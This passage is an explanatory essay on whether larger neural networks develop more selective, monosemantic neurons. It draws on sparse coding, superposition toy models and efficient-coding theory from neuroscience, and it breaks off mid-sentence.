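# Why sparse, selective features might emerge more strongly in larger models

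## What it means for a unit to be selective and for a model to be larger

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by passing numbers through layers of units. Each unit computes one number from the numbers in the layer before it. A unit is selective if only a narrow and coherent set of inputs raises its number. Some units in language models respond to French text and almost nothing else, while others respond to pieces of text with no evident connection. Developers keep building larger networks, which have more units, and researchers disagree about whether the units in these networks respond to fewer and more specific things, and why they would.

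Neuroscientists asked a version of this question first. *Sparse coding* (Foldiak and Endres, 2008) describes a range of codes that a brain might use. A local code, at one end of the range, gives each item its own neuron, as a keyboard gives each character its own key. Such a code is easy to read, but $N$ on-off neurons can represent at most $N$ items. A dense code, at the other end, represents each item as a pattern over the whole population. This allows up to $2^N$ patterns, but nobody can tell which item is present without looking at all the neurons. The same trade-off matters in mechanistic interpretability, the study of artificial networks by examining their parts, because selective units might let researchers read a network unit by unit.

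### Neurons, features and directions

Most of the networks in question are transformers, the design behind today's large language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each token, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Attention layers move information between tokens. Feed-forward layers, also called MLP layers, work on each token separately, and they hold about two-thirds of the parameters in the models that Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, examined. A neuron, in what follows, is one hidden unit of an MLP layer. It has one activation value per token:

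$$a_i = \sigma(u_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $x$ is the (normalised) residual stream at that token, $u_i$ holds the neuron's input weights, $b_i$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ is a function that maps negative sums to roughly zero. The neuron then adds $a_i$ times its output weights back to the residual stream. In many newer models, including the Qwen model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a neuron multiplies two weighted sums, one of which acts as a gate, but the result is still a single value per token. Vision transformers work the same way on image patches.

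A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this is JavaScript". Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three: any function of the input, any property that humans find understandable, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They wrote with the last one in mind and admitted that it is slightly circular. The circularity is a bigger problem here, because that definition assumes that features get dedicated neurons once a network is large enough, an assumption that the looser definition given first avoids.

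If a layer has $m$ neurons, its activations on one token are a list of $m$ numbers, or a point in an $m$-dimensional space. A feature direction is the direction in that space along which the network writes a feature. On the usual assumption, the activations are approximately a weighted sum:

$$h = \sum_j f_j w_j$$

where $f_j$ is how strongly feature $j$ is present and $w_j$ is its direction. The direction for JavaScript might run exactly along one neuron's axis, so that this neuron alone carries the feature. It might equally be a fixed pattern over fifty neurons.

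A monosemantic neuron responds to one feature, while a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. Gurnee and colleagues found a candidate monosemantic neuron in Pythia, a family of open language models. It is active on the keyword "return", which many programming languages use, only when the surrounding code is in Go. A polysemantic neuron in the smallest Pythia model responds to "prime factors", "International Coven" and a great many other phrases. When Gurnee and colleagues searched 10 billion tokens for the 20 places where this neuron was most active, 16 of them were German words beginning with "Schönhe". Someone who saw only that list would have taken the neuron for a detector of that word stem. The Go neuron could also have a second response so rare that it might never appear in a sample, which is why it is much harder to show that a neuron is monosemantic than that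 it is polysemantic.

### Why overlap and mixed neurons are different things

Superposition is the representation of more features than a layer has dimensions. A space of $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ directions at right angles to one another, so with more features than that, some directions must overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give a small case: three features in two dimensions, with directions of length 1 set 120 degrees apart. To read the first feature, one multiplies the activations by its direction:

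$$w_1 \cdot h = f_1 - \tfrac{1}{2} f_2 - \tfrac{1}{2} f_3$$

The last two terms are interference, the error in reading one feature caused by other active features whose directions overlap with its own. If only the second feature is active, with strength 1, the reading for the first is $-\tfrac{1}{2}$ instead of 0. A unit that sets negative values to zero removes this error, so the network can represent three features in two dimensions without error when only one is active. If all three are active at equal strength, they cancel and leave the same activations as when none is active, so no method of reading can tell the two cases apart. Superposition therefore causes little error when features are rarely active together, and Elhage and colleagues trained small artificial networks that adopted it under those conditions.

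Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer of a language model that all respond to the phrase "social security". Each also responds to many other things, sometimes more strongly, but the sum of their activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens the researchers observed.

Superposition in a layer of neurons brings polysemantic neurons with it. If there are more features than neurons, and each feature activates at least one neuron, then some neuron must respond to more than one. The reverse doesn't hold, as Shi and colleagues show with a rotation. Take two neurons and two features, French ($F$) and JavaScript ($J$), and let each neuron carry one feature. Now turn both feature directions by 45 degrees. The activations become

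$$a_1 = \frac{F - J}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad a_2 = \frac{F + J}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Both neurons now respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. The two feature directions are still at right angles, so they don't interfere, and there are no more features than dimensions. Adding the activations and dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ gives exactly $F$, and subtracting the first from the second and dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ gives $J$. Rotating the features relative to the neuron axes can therefore make neurons polysemantic without creating superposition, which depends only on how the features lie relative to one another.

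No operation in the residual stream singles out one axis over another, so nothing there discourages a rotation of this kind. In an MLP layer, however, $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately and would cut off the negative values that the example relies on. Elhage and colleagues call the neuron axes in such a layer a privileged basis, meaning that the network has some incentive to line its features up with the neurons. This incentive doesn't guarantee alignment, and a wide layer could have room for all its features at right angles and still consist of polysemantic neurons. A layer could also gain monosemantic neurons because its features line up better with the axes, without any change in how much the features overlap. Counts of monosemantic neurons are therefore only indirect evidence for or against superposition.

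### Why sparse activity is not yet selectivity

It is tempting to measure selectivity by how rarely a neuron is active, since that requires no judgement about meaning. There are two ways of taking the measurement. Suppose $a_{ik}$ is 1 if neuron $i$ is active on input $k$ and 0 if it is not, for $N$ neurons and $K$ inputs. Then

$$p_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k a_{ik}, \qquad q_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i a_{ik}$$

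are the fraction of inputs on which neuron $i$ is active and the fraction of neurons active on input $k$. Lifetime sparseness is $1 - p_i$, a property of one neuron across inputs. Population sparseness is $1 - q_k$, a property of one input across neurons. Averaged over the layer, the two have to agree:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_i\sum_k a_{ik} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k q_k$$

Both averages count the ones in the same grid and divide by the number of entries, so they are equal. *Sparse coding in the primate cortex* (Földiák, 2002) describes a practical use for this. Physiologists could rarely record many neurons at once, but they could test one neuron on many stimuli and infer how sparse the population must be on average.

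Real activations are graded, and the usual measure for them is

$$S = 1 - \frac{(\mathrm{E}[r])^2}{\mathrm{E}[r^2]}$$

where $r$ is the activation and $\mathrm{E}$ an average. *Deep Learning Predicts Correlation between a Functional Signature of Higher Visual Areas* applies it to units of image networks, averaging over 2,000 images for the lifetime version and over the units of a layer for the population version. For an on-off neuron active on a fraction $p$ of inputs it gives $1 - p$, as it should. With graded values the equality of the two averages breaks down, because $S$ is not linear in the activations; Foldiak and Endres restrict the equality to linear measures for this reason. Two neurons that sit constantly at 1 and 3 have a lifetime sparseness of 0 each, while the population sparseness on every input is 0.2.

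The maximum value of $S$ across the population also depends on the number of neurons, which complicates comparisons between layers of different widths. With $N$ neurons, the maximum is $1 - 1/N$, which is 0.9 for ten neurons and 0.99 for a hundred. *Accuracy optimized neural networks do not effectively model optic flow tuning* divides $S$ by this maximum, which puts layers of every width on a scale from 0 to 1.

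Even a perfect measurement of sparseness does not show which inputs a neuron groups together. The table below shows two codes, A and B, each with four neurons and the same eight inputs.

| Input | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript function 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| JavaScript function 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| French sentence 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
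| French sentence 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Geometry proof 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Geometry proof 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Soup recipe 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Soup recipe 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In both codes, every neuron fires on two of the eight inputs and every input activates one of the four neurons, so lifetime and population sparseness are both 0.75. Learning which neuron fired narrows the eight inputs to two, which is 2 bits of information about the input. It also gives 2 bits about the kind of text under code A, where it identifies one of the four kinds, but only 1 bit under code B, where two kinds remain possible. Neuron A1 fires only on JavaScript, while B1 fires on one JavaScript function and one French sentence, which have no obvious description in common. Földiák made the general point about brains that a code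 assigning random subsets of neurons to items can be exactly as sparse as one whose neurons stand for meaningful properties.

Activity can also be sparse without narrow tuning to the stimuli presented. *Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex* reports that only a small fraction of cells in rats responded vigorously to any given tone, even though the cells' frequency tuning was broad. Half the cells did not respond significantly to any of the sounds, and many of the remaining responses were brief or weak.

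Calling a unit selective therefore requires judging that the inputs it responds to belong together, and people can disagree about that. Suppose JavaScript function 1 draws a map of Paris and French sentence 1 is about the Seine. B1 may then be a Paris neuron after all, even though nothing in the network has changed. Tigges and colleagues note that whether a unit is labelled monosemantic or polysemantic can depend on such choices about what counts as a single concept. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that monosemanticity has no agreed operational definition and treat their own measures as proxies.

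Selectivity can also be measured by a neuron's output instead of the inputs that activate it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in a Llama model that adds the token "John" both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. This neuron looks mixed when judged by its inputs, but it has a single effect on the output. Selectivity here means selectivity for inputs unless the text says otherwise, but several of the best measurements are of outputs, and the two kinds of selectivity need not change together as models grow.

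### What rises, and what grows

"Selectivity rises with scale" can mean that the average neuron becomes more selective, that the number of selective neurons grows, or that their share of all neurons grows. These measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model with 1,000 neurons has 100 selective ones, and a model with 10,000 neurons has 500. The larger model has five times as many selective neurons, but their share is 5% instead of 10%. The average also depends on how selective those neurons are. If mixed neurons score 0 and the small model's selective neurons score 4, the small model averages 0.4. The large model averages 0.5 if its selective neurons score 10, but 0.3 if they score 6. Two papers could therefore report opposite trends for the same pair of models and both be correct.

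None of the three numbers measures how much the selective neurons contribute to a model's predictions. When Gurnee and colleagues switched off a single French neuron, the loss (the error in predicting the next token) on French text rose by 8% on average in the model with 70 million parameters and by 0.2% in the model with 6.9 billion.

Results that start from a feature rather than a neuron need careful interpretation, because one feature may be split among several neurons in a larger model. A small model may have one neuron for text in capital letters, where a larger model has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting in online posts. Each of these neurons is more selective than the small model's neuron. Yet someone who searches the larger model for "all capitals" needs several neurons to find it, and could conclude that the representation has become more spread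 out. Gurnee and colleagues suggest this splitting as one reason why the features they studied did not all follow the same trend with model size.

"Scale" is ambiguous too. The theories mostly concern width, the number of dimensions or neurons in a layer, with everything else fixed. For instance, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, widened a toy network while keeping the number of features in its data at 10,000. Most measurements instead compare models by their number of parameters, which developers raise by adding layers as well as by widening them. From the smallest to the largest Pythia model that Gurnee and colleagues used, parameters grew about a hundredfold but neurons only about fortyfold, from some 12,000 to 524,000, because each neuron in a wider model also has more weights. Larger models are often trained on more text as well, though the Pythia models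 all had the same data mixture and number of tokens. A trend across model sizes is therefore a fairly rough test of a theory about width.

The number of features can also grow without any change to the model. Researchers often fit a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as sparse sums of learned directions, and they choose in advance how many directions this set, or dictionary, may have. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes an early experiment in which researchers tried dictionaries of about 2,000 to 100,000 features on a model with 512 neurons. If a bigger dictionary yields finer features, that is evidence about the dictionary and the contents of the activations, since the model's neurons are no more selective than before.

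Researchers hold four positions on how selectivity changes with model size. The most intuitive is that extra room lets units specialise, so features that shared neurons in a small network get their own in a large one. Some theorists instead expect new features to fill the extra room, so that mixing persists. In the toy network of Guo and colleagues, the represented features outnumbered the dimensions at every width. Dravid and colleagues argue that a selective minority of units becomes more distinct from a mixed majority that grows faster. They identify the selective units by activation patterns that recur across independently trained models. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, holds that neurons are mostly selective at every size, with a small network having one neuron for cars in general where a large one has many for specific kinds of car.

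## The case from efficient coding that more neurons allow narrower tuning

The idea that extra capacity lets units specialise is much older than deep learning. It comes from efficient coding, a family of neuroscience theories which hold that sensory neurons convey as much information as possible with limited cells and activity. Under these theories, when neurons are plentiful but activity is tightly limited, the most efficient code uses a large population in which each neuron responds rarely and to something specific.

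### Barlow's economy of impulses

Barlow (1961), in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, treated a nerve pathway as a communication channel. Suppose the pathway has $F$ fibres, and in each short time interval a fibre either carries an impulse or doesn't. If each fibre carries one in a fraction $p$ of the intervals, the pathway can transmit at most

$$C = -F\,[\,p \log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)\,]$$

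bits per interval. Barlow's hypothesis was that the relays between the sense organs and the cortex recode their messages so as to lose little information while spending as few impulses as possible. Common inputs get outputs with few impulses, and rare inputs get the expensive outputs.

With more fibres, the same information can be sent with fewer impulses. To transmit 100 bits per interval, 200 fibres must each be active 11% of the time, which takes 22 impulses. With 2,000 fibres, each is active 0.56% of the time and the total falls to 11 impulses. Another tenfold increase in fibres lowers the total only to about 8, but the activity of each fibre keeps falling steeply. Barlow noted that the sensory cortex has vastly more cells than incoming fibres. Some cells might therefore be active so rarely that an animal could link a response, such as raising a paw, to one cell alone. He speculated that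 one active cell out of a million, with the active cell changing about ten times a second, could represent everything we experience at a given moment, much as a writer evokes a complex scene with a few words.

A rarely active cell doesn't have to represent something simple, as Barlow's smallest example illustrates. Two input fibres, A and B, are both seldom active, and B is almost always accompanied by A. The code that uses the fewest impulses on average sends an impulse in both output fibres only for the rarest input, which is B without A. One output fibre is therefore active exactly when A and B differ.

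In *Single Units and Sensation* (1972), Barlow proposed that the sensory system represents a stimulus as completely as possible with the fewest active neurons, and that each high-level neuron corresponds to a pattern of events about as complex as those that a word symbolises.

Barlow (2001) later withdrew part of this in *Redundancy reduction revisited*, conceding that the brain does not economise on neurons. The two human optic nerves contain about 2 million axons, while the first visual area of the cortex, V1, probably has about a billion neurons. The original hypothesis might still have held if firing rates in V1 were extremely low, but estimates of those rates had risen once physiologists recorded from unanaesthetised animals, and he saw no convincing evidence for a large reserve of almost silent cells.

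Barlow now had a different reason for wanting many neurons with little overlap. To learn that some input predicts food, an animal has to estimate how often that input occurs. If the neurons active for it are also active for other inputs, the count will include those inputs too. In a simple model that he developed with Gardner-Medwin, counting $R$ different inputs reliably took about $R$ neurons, although $\log_2 R$ are enough to tell the inputs apart. For 1,000 inputs, that is about 1,000 neurons instead of 10. This argument does not depend on energy, so it is more likely than the original one to apply to artificial networks. But it assumes that learning works by counting at individual neurons. The usual training of an artificial network adjusts all its weights together, and can in principle correct for overlap.

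### Why a larger dictionary needs fewer elements per image

Barlow's argument gives no procedure for finding an economical code. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, supplied one for images. They described a patch of an image, $I(x)$, as a weighted sum of basis functions $\phi_i$, small patterns that the algorithm learns, and minimised

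$$E = \sum_x \Big[I(x) - \sum_i a_i \phi_i(x)\Big]^2 + \lambda \sum_i S(a_i)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises activity, where $S$ might be the absolute value of a coefficient $a_i$ and $\lambda$ sets how much sparsity matters. The algorithm finds the coefficients that minimise $E$ for each patch, then adjusts the basis functions to lower $E$ further over many patches. Olshausen and Field trained 192 basis functions on 16 by 16 pixel patches from ten photographs of natural scenes. Most became small, oriented patterns at a particular scale, similar to the stimuli that drive simple cells in V1. Principal components analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance and has no sparsity penalty, produced patterns that mostly did not resemble those stimuli.

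*Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) defines a dictionary of basis functions as overcomplete when it has more elements than the input has effective dimensions. Many combinations of elements then reproduce the same image, and the sparsity penalty favours those that use few. For example, if a dictionary has two elements at right angles, and an input of length 1 lies midway between them, reproducing the input takes both elements at a strength of 0.71 each, so the absolute coefficients sum to 1.41. If the dictionary gains a third element that points along the input, a single coefficient of 1 is enough. The two old elements now have coefficients of zero for this input, so they respond to a narrower set of inputs than before, although the elements themselves have not changed.

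The old elements become inactive only because the algorithm compares all the elements with one another for every input. Each old element still matches the input at 0.71. An MLP neuron computes its activation from its own weights, without this comparison, so it would stay active if a better-matched neuron were added. Its tuning could become narrower only if training changed its weights or its constant. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) recommends sparse coding as a way to read features out of a trained network, which is also the idea behind sparse autoencoders. In that case, the comparison happens in the researchers' tool, not in the network.

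In *Learning real and complex overcomplete representations from the statistics of natural images*, Olshausen, Cadieu and Warland (2009) directly tested how dictionaries change as they grow. After preprocessing, their image patches had about 100 independent dimensions. A dictionary of 100 elements used 20 of them on an average patch, and its elements were rather alike, each responding to a range of orientations about 40 degrees wide. The researchers then learned dictionaries 2.5, 5 and 10 times overcomplete, training each size with 10%, 5% or 1% of the elements active. As either size or sparsity increased, the single group of similar elements split into distinct types. The largest and sparsest dictionary, with 1,024 elements, had three types: long ridges with narrow orientation tuning, gratings, and round blobs with no orientation tuning.

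So more elements did bring narrower tuning, but only for some of them. Measured by orientation alone, the blobs would seem to have become less selective. Olshausen and colleagues suggest that the blobs represent corners, junctions and the ends of lines, which would make them selective for features that orientation tuning doesn't measure. The experiment also can't show that larger dictionaries become sparser without being forced to, because the researchers set the percentage of active elements. *Highly overcomplete sparse coding* (Olshausen, 2013) comes closer to showing this, because it found that dictionaries near ten times overcomplete approximated images with a lower sum of absolute coefficients at a fixed quality of reconstruction. These dictionaries were only modestly better at removing noise from images.

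### When doubling the neurons halves the tuning width

*Neural and perceptual signatures of efficient sensory coding* (Ganguli and Simoncelli, 2016) makes the most precise prediction about how the number of neurons affects tuning. It models a population of $N$ noisy neurons that encodes one stimulus variable $s$, such as the orientation of an edge. Values of $s$ occur in the environment with probability $p(s)$, and each neuron responds to a limited range of values around its preferred value. Let $d(s)$ be the number of neurons per unit of stimulus near $s$, $w(s)$ the width of their tuning and $g(s)$ their peak response.

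Ganguli and Simoncelli start from identical, evenly spaced tuning curves and then warp the stimulus axis. Where the warping crowds neurons together, it narrows their tuning by the same factor, so $w \propto 1/d$. The precision with which an ideal observer could read the stimulus from the responses, measured by a quantity called Fisher information, is then proportional to $d^2 g$. Crowding helps twice, because it puts more neurons near the stimulus and also makes the response of each change more steeply. The best population maximises

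$$\int p(s) \log\!\big(d(s)^2 g(s)\big)\, ds \quad \text{subject to} \quad \int d(s)\, ds = N, \quad \int p(s) g(s)\, ds = R$$

where $R$ caps the total rate of impulses and stands for the limits of metabolism. At the maximum, shifting a neuron from one value of $s$ to another must bring no gain, which requires $2p(s)/d(s)$ to be the same everywhere. Density is therefore proportional to probability, and since the neurons must add up to $N$,

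$$d(s) = N p(s), \qquad w(s) \propto \frac{1}{N p(s)}$$

By the same reasoning, $g$ is constant. Doubling $N$ halves the tuning width at every stimulus value. The number of neurons active on one input is roughly $d \times w$, which stays constant. For instance, 18 neurons could evenly cover 180 degrees of orientation, each responding to a 20-degree range, with 2 active at a time. With 36 neurons, the range shrinks to 10 degrees, and 2 are still active.

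The halving largely follows from how the model is built, because the warping makes tuning width inversely related to neuron density. Ganguli and Simoncelli call this perhaps their strongest assumption and say that the solution is underdetermined without it. They made the same assumption earlier in *Implicit embedding of prior probabilities in optimally efficient neural populations* (2012) and found that density remained a power of the stimulus probability for a family of objectives. *Optimal decoding of dynamic stimuli encoded by heterogeneous populations of spiking neurons* (2019) describes a case with a narrow range of likely stimuli in which the best arrangement of neurons was shifted away from the most probable values. The paper attributes the shift either to the coupling of width to density or to the limits of Fisher information as a guide to actual errors.

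Recordings do support the assumption. In four sets of neurons, from the auditory nerve of cats to the visual cortex of macaques, the predicted widths explain 40% to 69% of the variance in the measured widths. But these tests show that tuning within one population is narrower at stimulus values where neurons are denser. They don't compare small populations with large ones. Ganguli and Simoncelli also didn't know $N$ or $R$, so they rescaled each predicted curve to fit the data, which removes the one factor that would test how width depends on population size.

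### When broader tuning is better

With several stimulus variables at once, the answer can reverse. Zhang and Sejnowski (1999), in *Neuronal Tuning*, derived how Fisher information depends on tuning width when the encoded variable has $D$ dimensions:

$$J \propto \eta\, g\, w^{D-2}$$

where $\eta$ is the number of neurons per unit volume of the stimulus space. The exponent has two sources. A neuron responds if the stimulus is within its range on all $D$ dimensions, so the number of responding neurons grows as $w^D$. Broader tuning also makes each response less informative about the exact position, by a factor of $1/w^2$. Narrow tuning is best for one dimension, width makes no difference for two, and broad tuning is best above that. At ten dimensions, halving the width would cut the information by a factor of 256.

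Nothing in this calculation limits the total activity, and that is what mainly separates it from Ganguli and Simoncelli's. Broader tuning brings in more neurons, all firing at full strength, at no charge. Suppose instead that the population has a fixed budget of impulses, $R = \eta\, g\, w^D$. Substituting this into Zhang and Sejnowski's formula gives

$$J \propto \frac{R}{w^2}$$

When activity is penalized, narrower tuning is better in any number of dimensions, until the tuning ranges become so small that they leave gaps. The case for narrow tuning in many dimensions therefore depends on that penalty. In *Optimal neuronal tuning for finite stimulus spaces*, Brown and Bäcker (2006) found that without the penalty, narrow tuning is best for one or two dimensions and an intermediate width is best for three or more, provided the range of stimuli is bounded, as any real one is.

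Even with a penalty, adding neurons narrows tuning much less when there are many dimensions. $N$ neurons must cover a $D$-dimensional volume without gaps, so the smallest usable width shrinks as $N^{-1/D}$. Doubling $N$ narrows tuning by 50% in one dimension, 29% in two and only 7% in ten. In every case, the volume each neuron covers halves, so the share of inputs that activate it halves too. A neuron could therefore become half as active while looking barely more specific on any single property a researcher varied. A token of text surely varies in more than two ways, so the one-dimensional result is a poor guide to the size of the effect in a language model. Ganguli and Simoncelli warn that extending their theory to several attributes at once is not straightforward.

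### What an active neuron costs in an artificial network

The usual training objective of a language model, predicting the next token, does not penalize active neurons. A dense model performs the same multiplications whether a neuron's value is 0 or 10. Developers usually add weight decay, but this penalizes large weights rather than activity. Efficient coding can therefore explain selectivity in these networks only if something else discourages activity, as the energy needed for firing does in the brain.

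Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, identified conditions under which units align with single factors, meaning independent properties that vary in the data. Neurons' activity must be non-negative, as firing rates are, and the network must minimise its energy, the average squared activity. The proof uses the fact that keeping activity non-negative can require adding a constant, which raises the energy. Take two independent factors $e_1$ and $e_2$ that each range from $-1$ to $1$. A neuron that carries $0.8e_1 - 0.6e_2$ can fall to $-1.4$, so it needs a constant of 1.4. A neuron that carries $e_1$ alone needs a constant of only 1. Both vary equally strongly, but if the factors are uniformly distributed, the mixed neuron has an average squared activity of 2.29 and the aligned one 1.33.

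Similar arithmetic gives a much larger energy penalty for misaligned neurons when features are rare. In the rotated code for French and JavaScript, the first neuron carries $(F - J)/\sqrt{2}$. JavaScript alone drives it to $-0.71$, so to stay non-negative it needs a baseline activity of 0.71, which it keeps up on every token that contains neither feature. If each feature is present on 1% of tokens with strength 1, the two rotated neurons have a combined average squared activity of about 0.52, against 0.02 for neurons aligned with the features. Non-negativity and limited energy together therefore favor alignment, while the geometry of the features alone does not.

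In simulations with six factors, Whittington and colleagues got aligned units from small linear networks only when they combined non-negativity with penalties on both activity and weights. Deeper networks also aligned, but their early layers stayed mixed when the inputs were a nonlinear function of the factors. Alignment also requires factors that vary independently. If objects always appear in the same places, the theory no longer predicts separate neurons for an animal's location and for its position relative to an object. For networks that reconstruct mixed inputs, the corrected version of the theorem adds the assumptions that the neurons are a linear function of the factors and that the total size of the read-out weights is fixed. A counterexample shows that the result fails without these assumptions.

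Sparsity penalties did not produce alignment in these experiments, which seems to contradict Olshausen and Field. The data probably explain the difference. Two uniform factors have an average absolute value of 0.5 each, while an equal mixture of them averages 0.47, so a penalty on absolute values is slightly lower for the mixture. For the rare French and JavaScript features, the penalty is lower for the aligned code, at 0.020 against 0.028. Features of natural images and text are mostly rare, so a sparsity penalty should favour alignment there, if something in training acts as such a penalty.

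Language models meet these conditions only in part. Older designs keep activations roughly non-negative. Newer designs that multiply two weighted sums can produce strongly negative values, which removes much of the disadvantage of mixing. Weight decay acts as one of the penalties that Whittington and colleagues used, but training normally omits their penalty on activity.

The metabolic explanation for sparse firing does not apply to artificial networks, but Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) offer noise as a complementary explanation that could. In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, they trained networks on inputs with random noise added. The noise acted like three extra terms in the loss, which made neurons fire sparsely and specialise in the features that vary most across the dataset. Noise in the training labels can have a similar effect. *Regularization by Misclassification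 in ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) reports sparse activation patterns in experiments ranging from a single neuron with random label errors to a 20-layer image classifier trained on softened labels. Text has this kind of noise because the same words can have many continuations. But too much label noise can "destroy" the network during training, as that paper puts it, and a unit that has stopped responding is sparse without being selective.

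### Whether the pressure grows with the network

To explain why larger networks are more selective, we need either a pressure that increases with size or a fixed pressure that has more effect when there are more neurons. Whittington and colleagues derive a saving per neuron that does not depend on the width of the layer. Width does matter to their theorem about reconstruction, which requires at least as many neurons as factors, a condition that a wider layer is more likely to meet.

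Beyond that point, the energy argument gives no reason to specialise further. Whittington and colleagues point out that four copies of a neuron, each with half the activity and half the output weights, do the same job as the original at the same energy. Splitting a neuron for capital letters into three neurons for particular kinds of capitals can even increase the total energy. If each new neuron responds to its kind of capital as strongly as the old one did and has the same output weights, the activity energy stays the same but the sum of squared output weights triples. Training would have to reward the finer distinction in some other way, for instance because the three kinds of capitals predict different next words.

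Resistance to noise is more closely connected with width. In *How Can We Be So Dense?*, Ahmad and Scheinkman (2019) argue that sparse codes tolerate noise and interference better than dense ones, provided the layer has enough dimensions. If two unrelated inputs each activate 20 random neurons, they share 4 on average in a layer of 100 but only 0.4 in a layer of 1,000, so wider layers make it easier to keep sparse patterns apart. Sparse networks for recognising digits and spoken commands did become more robust at competitive accuracy, but Ahmad and Scheinkman had built the sparsity in. The results therefore show a benefit of sparse codes, but not that ordinary training finds them. Small and large models in a family often learn from the same text, so the amount of noise in their data is the same. A wider layer might respond to that noise differently, but testing this would take an experiment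 across widths.

All the arguments for narrower tuning also hold fixed what the neurons have to represent. Barlow's larger channel carries the same information as the smaller one, Olshausen's larger dictionaries describe the same patches at the same quality, and Ganguli and Simoncelli's population encodes one variable whatever its size. But a larger language model predicts text better, so it presumably represents more about each token. If 2,000 fibres have to carry 1,000 bits instead of 100, each is active 11% of the time, the same as in the 200-fibre pathway, and the total rises to 220 impulses. Adding neurons lowers the activity of each neuron only if the number of neurons grows faster than the information they have to carry.

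## The case from superposition that wider layers share less

Superposition theory also predicts that widening a layer can make it more selective, but its argument rests on prediction error alone and needs no penalty on activity. A network with more useful features than dimensions must either leave some features out or let their directions overlap. With more dimensions, it can leave out fewer features or reduce the overlap.

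### Dropping a feature or accepting interference

Most of this theory builds on the toy model that Elhage and colleagues trained. Its input $f$ is a list of $n$ feature values, each of which is usually zero and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses this list into $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then tries to rebuild it:

$$h = Wf, \qquad \hat f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top} h + b)$$

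The columns of $W$ are the feature directions $w_i$. The network adds a constant $b_i$ to its reading of each feature and then applies the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Training minimises the squared error, weighting each feature by its importance $I_i$.

If only feature $i$ is active, at strength 1, the error is

$$I_i\big(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(|w_i|^2 + b_i)\big)^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} I_j\, \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot w_j + b_j)^2$$

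The first term is the error on the active feature, which is large if the network has dropped it. The second is interference with the readings of all the other features. Without the ReLU, every overlap between directions adds error, and representing more features than there are dimensions never helps. With the ReLU, negative overlaps add no error as long as only one feature is active. A slightly negative $b_j$ also removes the error from small positive overlaps, though it weakens the correct readings too.

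The trained networks resolved this trade differently depending on how rare the features were. Each network had two dimensions in which to represent five features of varying importance. When the features were always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the network kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

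### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work out the smallest case exactly, with two independent features and a one-dimensional layer. Each feature is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The network stores them in opposite directions, as $h = f_1 - f_2$, and recovers them as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. If only one feature is present, $h$ is 1 or $-1$ and both readings are correct. The readings fail only when both features are present, because the features cancel and both readings are 0.

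That happens with probability $p^2$, while each feature has variance $p(1-p)$, so the fraction of the variance that the readings leave unexplained is

$$\frac{p^2}{p(1-p)} = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

This is 11% for features present on a tenth of inputs and 1% for features present on a hundredth. A linear decoder, which can only scale $h$ and add a constant, leaves exactly half the variance of each feature unexplained, however rare the features are. Storing one feature more strongly than the other wouldn't help, since the two explained fractions always sum to 1. A linear test for a feature can score poorly even when the network can recover that feature almost perfectly.

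Dropping the second feature gives an expected squared error of $p$, and sharing gives $2p^2$. At $p = 0.01$, sharing reduces the error from 0.01 to 0.0002. Sharing is better whenever $p$ is below one half, or below one third if the network can output the average value of the feature it drops.

If the data contain only these two features, adding a second dimension gives each its own and removes the remaining 0.0002 of error. But if the network has also dropped a third feature, equally rare and important, using the new dimension for that feature would reduce the error by 0.01, fifty times as much as separating the first two. So wider layers share less only once no features worth adding remain.

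### How added width is divided among features

The same reasoning extends to any number of features once there is a measure of how much room each one has. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the capacity of feature $i$ as

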